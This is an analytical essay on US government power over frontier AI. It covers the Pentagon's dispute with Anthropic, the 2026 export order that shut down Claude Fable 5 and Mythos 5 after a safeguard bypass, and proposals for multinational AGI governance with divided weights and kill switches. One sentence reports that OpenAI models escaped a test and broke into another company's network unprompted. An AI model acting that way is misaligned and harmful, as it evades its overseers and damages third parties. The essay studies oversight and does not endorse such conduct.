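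Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not Anthropic, makes military decisions, and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He described the restrictions as Anthropic's judgement of what Claude could do safely, much as a manufacturer might refuse to certify an aircraft for a certain load. That reasoning fits the restriction on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance. Claude may well be able to search through Americans' data already, and Anthropic also objected to surveillance because the law had not caught up.

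An "all lawful uses" clause also leaves open who decides what is lawful. Within the executive branch, the president decides, because an order by Trump makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding. A court could disagree, but only if someone brought a case. When the government acts in secret, the clause therefore restrains the military much less than it appears to.

The dispute also divided people in unusual ways. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, from groups including retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only one supporting the government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined the libertarian Cato Institute in a brief for Anthropic. Guariglia (2026) reported the August judgment for the foundation in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully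 Retaliated Against Anthropic*. Still, people who want to protect Americans from surveillance have reason to be uneasy about relying on a clause in a software contract, because a company can drop the clause whenever it wants the business.

Congress could settle the matter, because the Constitution gives it power to make rules for the armed forces. A law against autonomous killing or mass surveillance would bind every supplier and have democratic authority that Anthropic lacks. Katsas wrote that it was for "the President and the Secretary of War" to balance the risks of military AI, but that reflects the laws Congress has passed so far. In Lin's account, Congress wrote those laws and received letters from Hegseth announcing the designation. The letters did not explain what less intrusive measures he had considered, which the committees were entitled to ask.

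### What the refusal achieved

Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance. Lin protected Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with defence contractors for their non-military work, while the D.C. Circuit left the Pentagon free to exclude Claude. Even if Anthropic had won completely, the Pentagon could still have bought an unrestricted model from another company.

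OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the ban. If the department followed Hegseth's January order, the contract must allow any lawful use. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Amodei was judging a competitor's contract, but the difficulty he described is real, because a technical safeguard protects the public only if the supplier can keep it in place when the customer wants it removed.

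A supplier's refusal is a weaker check than an official's, because an order that must pass through ten officials fails if any one of them blocks it, while a government looking for a supplier needs only one to agree. If five labs could do the work and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the government would still find a willing lab 67% of the time. The labs would also not decide independently, since each would have seen what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

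Refusing works better for a lab whose product the government cannot easily replace. Officials returned to Anthropic within weeks because they wanted Mythos, even though Trump had written that the government did not need the company's technology. Their interest gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but not enough to persuade the Pentagon to accept its two restrictions. The government could also apply pressure in other ways, including the export order that shut down two of Anthropic's models in June.

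The lawsuits did more for transparency than for the restrictions. They made public the emails between Amodei and Michael, the four-page memo, and the government's concession that Anthropic lacked access. Anyone can now read what the Pentagon demanded and judge its reasons. In Bovens's terms, Lin's court was a forum that could question officials and impose consequences, and it did both within six months. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, Truman had to drop his inquiry on Stimson's word alone.

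### The same dispute with every lab under command

Hegseth's second threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act, would have come closer to single-government control of frontier AI. Anthropic would have remained a private company, but it would have had to supply Claude on his terms. It could still have sued, as the steel companies did when Truman seized their mills, and a judge might have ruled that the Act did not authorize this. If Congress had clearly given the president power to command every lab, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case.

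Government ownership would have ended the dispute much earlier. Suppose Amodei ran a federal AI laboratory and told Hegseth that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons. Hegseth could immediately replace him with someone who thought it was. With no contract to negotiate, the Pentagon would not have to publicly demand "all lawful uses". An agency cannot normally sue the officials it answers to, and the laboratory could not claim in court that it had lost customers. Amodei could not easily rely on free speech, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

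His engineers could still resign, leak documents or complain to an inspector general. But those who resigned could not join a competitor with different rules, and those who leaked classified information could go to prison. Congress could ask questions only if it knew what to ask about, and the public would probably never see the emails.

The Pentagon got its unrestricted AI anyway, so a supporter of government control could fairly say that private ownership only delayed it and made little difference to the military's capabilities. But the delay gave outsiders time to learn what the Pentagon wanted and object to it, and Anthropic's lawsuit gave them a judge's account of how the Pentagon had behaved. With government labs, outsiders would depend on the executive to disclose this information.

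The people with the most at stake could try to sue in Anthropic's place, but they would struggle to get a court to hear their case. An American under secret military surveillance would first have to find out about it. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had brought against a surveillance law, because they could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was about to.

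## The June 2026 order that shut down two models

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was able to refuse because it had other customers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department cut those customers off from Anthropic's two best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, sent the company a letter about the models, and that night Anthropic switched both off worldwide. The order stayed in force for 18 days.

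### What Amazon found

Anthropic had released Mythos and Fable on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. Fable was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

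According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around these safeguards and got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

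The two sides disagree about how serious the finding was and what happened next. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

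Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result. But Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*, citing the New York Times, reports that some of the officials involved also came to think the document behind the alarm was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. The finding was probably minor, though officials who had a few hours to judge it could not have been sure.

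### The letter

Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an individual licence to export either model to any country or give any "foreign person" access to it. The term covers companies incorporated outside the United States and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own researchers. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

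The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and no reliable way to check their nationality, so it could comply only by blocking all users, including Americans.

That may have been what the government wanted. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, notes that officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users. He found no clear, ready-to-use law that would have let them order this directly. Export controls apply to foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so the government obtained a domestic shutdown that Congress had probably never authorised.

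### Is using a model an export?

Export controls limit what companies may send abroad, chiefly weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. They also cover knowledge. If an engineer in California gives controlled designs to a French colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to France, under what is called the "deemed export" rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally sets these controls through public rules, but it can also tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter.

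Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first covers exports that might help military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia. Officials feared these services would obtain the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story. Yet the order applied to foreigners from every country, so a Canadian hospital needed a licence too. The second provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before.

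The main legal doubt is whether a user of Fable receives any controlled technology. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. The user sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back without seeing the weights. In 2016 the Bureau wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The Harvard essay answers that the deemed export rule excludes ordinary finished programs, even though programmers can sometimes work backwards from one to something like its source code.

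Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal authority plausible. He thought export controls fitted the model weights best, although controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers who might be needed to fix the problem. An answer that helped someone build an export-controlled hacking tool might also count as technology under the law. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters did not work. He also pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it. The order probably went beyond the law in restricting ordinary users, but no court has ruled on this.

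### How access came back

Anthropic complied and negotiated. Its technical staff met officials almost daily, and its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction, according to sources in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations and to let its foreign employees use it. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

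Commerce published no conditions, but Anthropic had made concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. After the controls ended, it was still coordinating with officials over which other organisations could have Mythos.

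According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He may have meant only the new classifier. But a government that can switch a model off can also privately ask for changes to it, and outsiders cannot tell what it asked for. A president who wanted models that favoured him could use the same kind of negotiation, without needing a lab's engineers to plant a secret loyalty.

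On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the administration's request, without having received a letter. It said that a wider release would follow in the coming weeks and that such government reviews were not sustainable. Trump's executive order of 2 June had described early government access as voluntary. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take the voluntary route, according to S&P Global (2026). After June, a lab would be taking a considerable risk by refusing early access.

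### The challenges in court and Congress

The first lawsuit came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It sued on 23 June because some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion argued, among other things, that Congress must clearly authorise an agency to make decisions of such economic importance. The Supreme Court had relied on that principle in February when it struck down Trump's emergency tariffs.

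Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case once it had the models back. Courts can sometimes rule on a short-lived order that the government might repeat, but only if a plaintiff continues the case. A company that has just recovered its service has little reason to pay for more litigation, so an agency can avoid a ruling by lifting each order within a few weeks.

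Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with another Democrat and two Republicans. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained twelve questions. The four asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. They wanted answers by 26 June, but Commerce does not appear to have published a reply.

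Kessler answered a little of this when he testified in July. He said no other department had reviewed the order because a private letter, unlike an ordinary licence application, does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said his own bureau had not done the technical assessment, which was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce.

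On 3 August five Democratic senators asked for much of the same information in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They wanted to know the standards for restricting a model, a company's rights to notice, rebuttal and appeal, and the legal basis for any model changes that officials had demanded "formally or informally". They also asked how the administration would avoid cutting off allied users.

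### Who could see, question, refuse, reverse or remove

Very few people could see the decision while Commerce was making it. Its letters to individual companies are confidential, and the public read this one because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Even Anthropic could not tell from the letter what the specific security problem was.

A court could have demanded reasons for the order, but the case ended before it did. A congressional committee can also demand them, and Kessler's hearing produced a few, but four representatives writing on their own have no power to compel an answer.

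It was even harder for anyone to refuse. Lutnick did not need any other department's agreement, and the National Security Agency, which knows most about cyberattacks, reportedly had no part in the decision. Anthropic's staff would have risked prosecution if they had left the models running.

Lutnick had the power to reverse the order, and he did. The president could have overruled or dismissed him; otherwise, only Congress could have removed him, through impeachment. Voters had no direct way to respond until the midterm elections in November, when they could change who sat in Congress but not who ran the Commerce Department.

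### The allies

Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the launch, the US government made the model unavailable in Britain. Christakis found no sign that the US had consulted or even warned its allies.

Lutnick's letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence but offered foreign governments no procedure. The problems of Legion's Canadian developers came before an American judge only because their employer was American. Lutnick was travelling with Trump to the G7 summit in France that week, so allied leaders had a chance to complain in person. But the summit was not a forum in Bovens's sense, because the other leaders could not require an explanation or penalise a bad one.

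The allies mostly protested. A European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the order showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. In France, politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left said the country was too dependent on American AI. Their anger may have added to the pressure on Washington, but there is little sign that it shaped the terms on which access returned. When Lutnick first relaxed the order, Anthropic restored Mythos to a set of American organisations, while its international partners had to wait.

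Many Europeans called the order a "kill switch" aimed at them. Christakis thinks this is wrong, since Americans lost the models too and the restriction on foreigners came from the only law available. He is more critical of the restriction as a security measure, because it covered a French engineer defending a hospital's network but not an American criminal. Whether the order was aimed at Europeans matters for judging Washington's motives, but his answer would be little comfort to an ally. The United States had cut off its allies without intending to, and they had no way to make it consider them.

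### For and against the order

Loveless, writing as an export lawyer in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for suspending access first and judging the technical merits later. On this view, an official who believes that a public model could help foreign spies break into computer networks cannot wait for a hearing. Suspension is the cautious course because customers lose a few weeks of service if it is a mistake, whereas data stolen or a power grid damaged during a mistaken delay may be beyond recovery.

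Anthropic had also encouraged the government to worry by warning in April that an earlier version of Mythos was too dangerous for wide release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that a government will sooner or later believe a company that keeps calling its own product a weapon. In July, according to the senators' letter, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. Some government body needs to be able to act within hours when something like this happens.

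But urgency excuses only the lack of a hearing beforehand. Commerce could have published its reasons a week later and let Anthropic answer them before an independent reviewer, but it did neither. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the department to lift the restrictions, partly because defenders use the same abilities to find and fix flaws in their own software.

The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the danger. A senior official said that Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A careless reaction is a fair reason to trust a company less, but officials could easily confuse carelessness with disrespect, especially when Hegseth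 was publicly celebrating the order and his department was fighting Anthropic in court. None of this proves retaliation. But in September Lutnick described Anthropic as "back on the right side" (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*), which suggests that the company's political standing mattered, not just the safety of its models.

The quick reversal is the best evidence that officials acted in good faith. It is weaker evidence that the system worked, because the man who imposed the order also decided when to end it. He did so after private talks with a company that was preparing to go public and badly needed the order lifted.

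### Who would check the checker

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Intelligence agencies could help a president judge a claim like Amazon's better than a cabinet secretary could in an afternoon. But the president can fire Clayton, and the agencies he oversees work largely in secret. The main outside check on him would be the intelligence committees of Congress, which, like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, can learn a lot but share very little of it with the public.

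Dario Amodei wants Congress to write the rules. He argued shortly before Lutnick's letter arrived that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found the risks unacceptable, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he went further, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

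Sacks called this "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep out competitors, and Sacks had accused Anthropic of it before. He has some grounds for suspicion. Large labs can pay for assessments and embedded evaluators more easily than new ones can, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who all run frontier labs or their parent companies, had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. But a waiting period hurts the leading lab most, and few companies would propose a power to stop their own training in order to make money.

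Capture by the president may be the greater danger. Hundreds of millions of people noticed when Fable disappeared, but no customer would have used a model whose training run the government blocked, so the government could punish a lab this way without anyone outside knowing. The power Amodei proposes would therefore need published findings and a quick appeal to a court even more than Lutnick's did.

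Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, offers the most detailed answer to this problem. He would make CAISI an independent agency with its own legal powers. It would normally review a frontier model for 30 days before release. If someone reported an urgent danger, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim against its earlier tests and could then impose a temporary order. It would have another 30 days to get independent confirmation and publish a written decision, or the order would lapse. For a narrow bypass like Amazon's, the remedy might be a patch and closer monitoring instead of a shutdown.

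The agency's leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms. Several accredited evaluators would compete, and Congress would fund the agency so that it did not depend on fees from the labs. Courts could review its orders, the Government Accountability Office would audit it, and it would close unless Congress renewed it. This would give several people outside the executive the means to check the agency, though they would still need the will to do so. Fixed terms would protect the agency's leaders only as long as the courts let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss them.

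CAISI is far from able to do this. Rasser puts its staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. Critics say CAISI is already too political because the Commerce Secretary can dismiss its head at will, and Rasser agrees with them about CAISI as it is now.

Rasser also wants the United States and its allies to accept one another's security evaluations, starting with a network of ten governments that already work together on testing. Next they would agree on common tests, and much later they would coordinate export controls. An ally could then examine the evidence for an American restriction and might have its own test results that contradicted it. But the American agency would still issue the emergency order, and Rasser does not propose giving allies a vote on it.

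## A plan for a project governed by several democracies

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed giving America's allies votes on the most important decisions about AI, along with the means to switch it off. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he describes a joint project in which nine democracies, led by the United States, would develop AGI and restrict frontier training by anyone else on their territory. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He also wrote a draft treaty to give people something concrete to criticise, and he expects to be wrong about many of the specifics.

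### Why the first AGI project might govern the world

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill starts from the possibility that whoever builds AGI first becomes a world government without planning to. The argument assumes that developers can get an AI to follow their instructions reliably. Someone then has to choose those instructions, most obviously the project's governing board. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the board will soon control superintelligence while everyone else has something far weaker. The board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone from catching up. Ordinary governments would then regain power only if the board chose to hand it back.

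This is much less likely if progress is slow or soon stalls, or if the project depends on outside suppliers who can refuse it. MacAskill thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely but does not claim to know how fast or how concentrated it would be.

The project might end up governing the world, so it matters a great deal who governs it. A company's board isn't designed to hold political power, and its AI might simply obey the chief executive. A single government has more legitimacy, but if it became authoritarian, no other government would have enough control over the AI to oppose it. In a coalition, the other members might have enough control to do so. MacAskill also points out that the rest of the world would find a coalition harder to restrain, since it would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. He in effect accepts a somewhat higher chance of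 a world government in exchange for a lower chance that an autocrat runs it.

He would not give every country an equal say. He argues that the United States would probably never agree to that and might go ahead alone if pressed. Global democracy might also make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a joint project. He also argues that including every country would add little representation. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while going from a few hundred million voters to all eight billion people multiplies it by only ten or so.

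That last argument only weakly supports his own coalition. The United States has about 340 million people and the nine founding countries have about 760 million, so adding eight allies roughly doubles the number of people represented. The case for including them rests almost entirely on the danger that the United States stops being a democracy, or that its president uses AI in ways that American courts and legislators cannot prevent.

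MacAskill tentatively calls an international project the best feasible option, but he worries that it would make slow or bad decisions and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make AI do what they intend. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the group does not plan to pursue most of this line of research further.

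### The original Intelsat

The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) why it chose to work with other countries. It wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and a network that would reach developing countries, which the telephone company AT&T had little commercial reason to serve. Imposing a system would also have won it fewer friends. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build the network with other countries, and in August 1964 the first governments signed interim terms.

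The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Later members could take no more than 17% in total, and every existing share would shrink in proportion to make room for them. The American share therefore could not fall below 50.6%, which was enough to win an ordinary vote alone.

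On fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5 points. The United States therefore needed some European support, because its other main partners, Canada, Australia and Japan, had only 8.5 points between them. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within sixty days, so the Europeans could delay the United States but not block it if the other three took its side.

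The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The interim terms had obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent ones, which took effect in 1973. The permanent treaty, reproduced in DIPublico's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), barred any member's representative from casting more than 40% of the votes. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four representatives, or the support of all but three representatives, whatever their share of the votes. The second option allowed the other members to overrule the United States, which they could not do before. By 1996 the American share had fallen to 19% in an organisation of 139 countries, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International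 Satellite Organizations* (1996) by the GAO, Congress's auditor. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

The United States agreed to accept weaker terms later in return for speed and early control, at a time when everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. Its lead in AGI might grow instead, and MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that it might then be less willing to make the same trade. MacAskill's draft treaty is also temporary, and its members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But if AGI led to superintelligence within a year or two, the United States could be renegotiating with allies whose consent it no longer needed.

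### Members and shares

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share secret intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. MacAskill admits that this is unfair to most of the world and defends it as perhaps the only version the United States would accept. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to improve the chance that China will join later. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei".

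| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders | 15% in total | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% in total | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% in total | Governments only |

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member. It would receive some of the profits, restricted access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would cut countries not in good standing out of all AI-related trade. MacAskill wants outsiders to gain from the project so that they have less reason to steal its weights or race against it.

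The project would hire one or more existing labs to build its models, as Intelsat hired companies to build satellites. It would pay for training runs three or even ten times larger than the labs would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill thinks that is worth accepting for a long lead, which would let the project stop or slow down at dangerous moments. He expects the largest single run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The eight smaller founders would owe $150 billion of that, or nearly $19 billion each if split equally.

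MacAskill's summary describes a ban on frontier training outside the project, but his draft treaty is closer to a licensing system. A member could allow training runs above 10²⁷ calculations if the project approved them and inspectors confirmed that the model would not learn to automate AI research in any meaningful way. His list of major decisions does not include approving these runs or changing the threshold. The United States could apparently do both with its own votes, and so let an American company train outside the project.

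The list of major decisions includes which lab to hire, when to deploy a model or release its weights, who may join, and how to enforce or amend the treaty. It also includes limits on the written principles the AI must follow. MacAskill thinks these limits should rule out loyalty to any one country or person. A secret loyalty would then breach the treaty, but someone would still have to detect it.

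### Dividing the weights

MacAskill does not want the allies to depend on votes alone, because a president could ignore a vote and send soldiers to the data centres. If technically possible, the project would encrypt its model weights so that nobody could read them unless two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed.

He suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person dividing the secret picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives the three people the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), one each. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One person alone learns nothing about the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six people out of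 nine, the person dividing the secret would use a curve that takes six points to determine. In practice the secret would be the key that unlocks the weights, and computers would do the arithmetic with very large whole numbers.

Unlocking the weights would require six of the nine shares, so any four founders could keep them locked by withholding theirs. Six founders could also unlock the weights without the United States, a power the allies would not have in a vote, so the United States would probably insist that its share always be one of the six.

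The method protects stored weights better than weights in use. A data centre normally needs the complete weights to run a model, and whoever controls the building then might be able to copy them. Since the project would presumably run its best models all day, the allies would need hardware that hid the weights even from its operators.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half on the territory of the other founders, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to "kill switches" that shut down the data centres. MacAskill does not specify how many leaders would have to act together. If one were enough, New Zealand could halt the world's leading AI project. He concedes that the United States might not accept this and offers Lukas Finnveden's milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United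 States owned half of the chips, a president who broke the treaty would keep that half even if the other founders destroyed theirs.

### Counting the votes

MacAskill does not work through what his percentages would mean in practice, so the following calculations are not his. Suppose first that other governments buy the whole 23% and that every share carries a vote. With 52%, the United States wins any ordinary vote alone. A major decision requires two-thirds, so it needs another 14.7 points. The other eight founders have 15, so the decision just passes, with 67%, if they all agree. If one founder with an average stake refuses, the United States needs votes from shareholders that are not founders.

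The rest of the world combined has 48%. It can block a major decision but can never outvote the United States. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the other members could not formally penalise the United States for breaking it unless the United States voted for the penalty.

The American position gets stronger if other governments buy fewer shares. Companies worth more than $1 trillion, most of which are American, could buy some of the 23%, but they could not vote. If "two-thirds" means two-thirds of the voting shares, every share that goes to a company or stays unsold raises the American percentage of the vote.

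| Bought by other governments, out of 23 points | US share of the vote | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| 10 | 59.8% | 6.0 |
| 5 | 63.4% | 2.7 |
| 0 | 67.5% | None |

If no government buys in, the United States has 52 of the 77 voting shares and can meet the two-thirds requirement alone. The only remaining check is a separate rule that six of the nine founders must also agree. MacAskill includes that rule in his summary and in his table of proposals, but not in the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the vote. The draft also omits the divided weights and the kill switches. These omissions look like oversights in a work in progress, but a country that signed the draft as written might have no power to stop anything.

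Even the last row of the table may overstate the allies' voting power. Only countries that have supplied more than 1% of the investment get a seat on the board, and countries in good standing would receive their 10% without investing. If those shares carried no votes, the American share of the vote would rise to 52 out of 67, or 78%.

A large foreign buyer could also weaken the allies. MacAskill wants China to be able to invest, and he sets no limit on how much one country may buy. If China bought the whole 23%, it would have more votes than the eight smaller founders combined. China and the United States could then reach 75% together, and the rule about founders would again be the only protection for the other democracies.

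The 1964 formula would close part of this gap. If a major decision needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 points, the United States could never make one alone, however few shares other governments bought. The allies would still need the founders' rule, because the United States could get the extra points from China.

### Would a coalition resist an autocrat?

MacAskill thinks a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian, because each member will fear losing power to the others and so will insist on checks. He also argues that few democratic leaders want authoritarian rule, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want it than one leader picked at random.

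Invented numbers can illustrate the second argument. Suppose each of the nine leaders has a 10% chance of wanting to use the project to seize power, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least six want to at the same time is about 0.006%, or roughly one in 16,000. With one country in charge, the chance that its leader wants to is 10%.

But political changes often spread across borders. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a shared authoritarian turn, perhaps after a war or a financial crisis, in which each leader has a 55% chance of wanting to seize power, compared with 5% in normal times. Each leader's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least six want it together is about 3.6%, more than 500 times higher than before. The coalition is still safer than a single country, but by a factor of about three instead of 1,600. MacAskill's survey figure suggests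 that a shared turn is possible, since nearly a third of people in the likely member countries thought well of rule by a strong leader or the military.

Leaders could also vote for something they do not want. A prime minister whose country depends on American troops might approve a dangerous AI deployment to keep those troops. An American president who already had one of the six votes needed would have to win over only five other leaders.

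These odds apply only to major decisions. The president can make ordinary decisions without anyone else's agreement, so for those the chance is 10% again. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes deploying a model, but not what a member government does with it afterwards. A president who wanted to identify protest organisers might therefore need the allies' agreement only once, when they approved a model for general use. The draft includes a promise that countries will not use AI "to persecute people on its own soil", but it is among the assurances to non-members, and enforcing it against the United States would require American votes.

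MacAskill's argument from mutual fear is probably his better one, because it does not depend on leaders having good intentions. A Japanese government would want safeguards against American domination whatever it thought of democracy. But those safeguards would mainly protect governments from one another. Nine governments could agree never to use AI against each other while leaving each free to use it against its own citizens. Allies can also be slow to act when a member weakens its own democracy, as the European Union found with Hungary.

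### Selling shares instead

Foreigners could also get a stake in AGI without a treaty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies build AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. A host government, most likely the American one, would regulate the companies and could block unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreign shareholders to sell. Governments that accepted common safety rules might be allowed to buy shares with many more votes than others. Bostrom suggests that a single foreign country might own up to about 20%.

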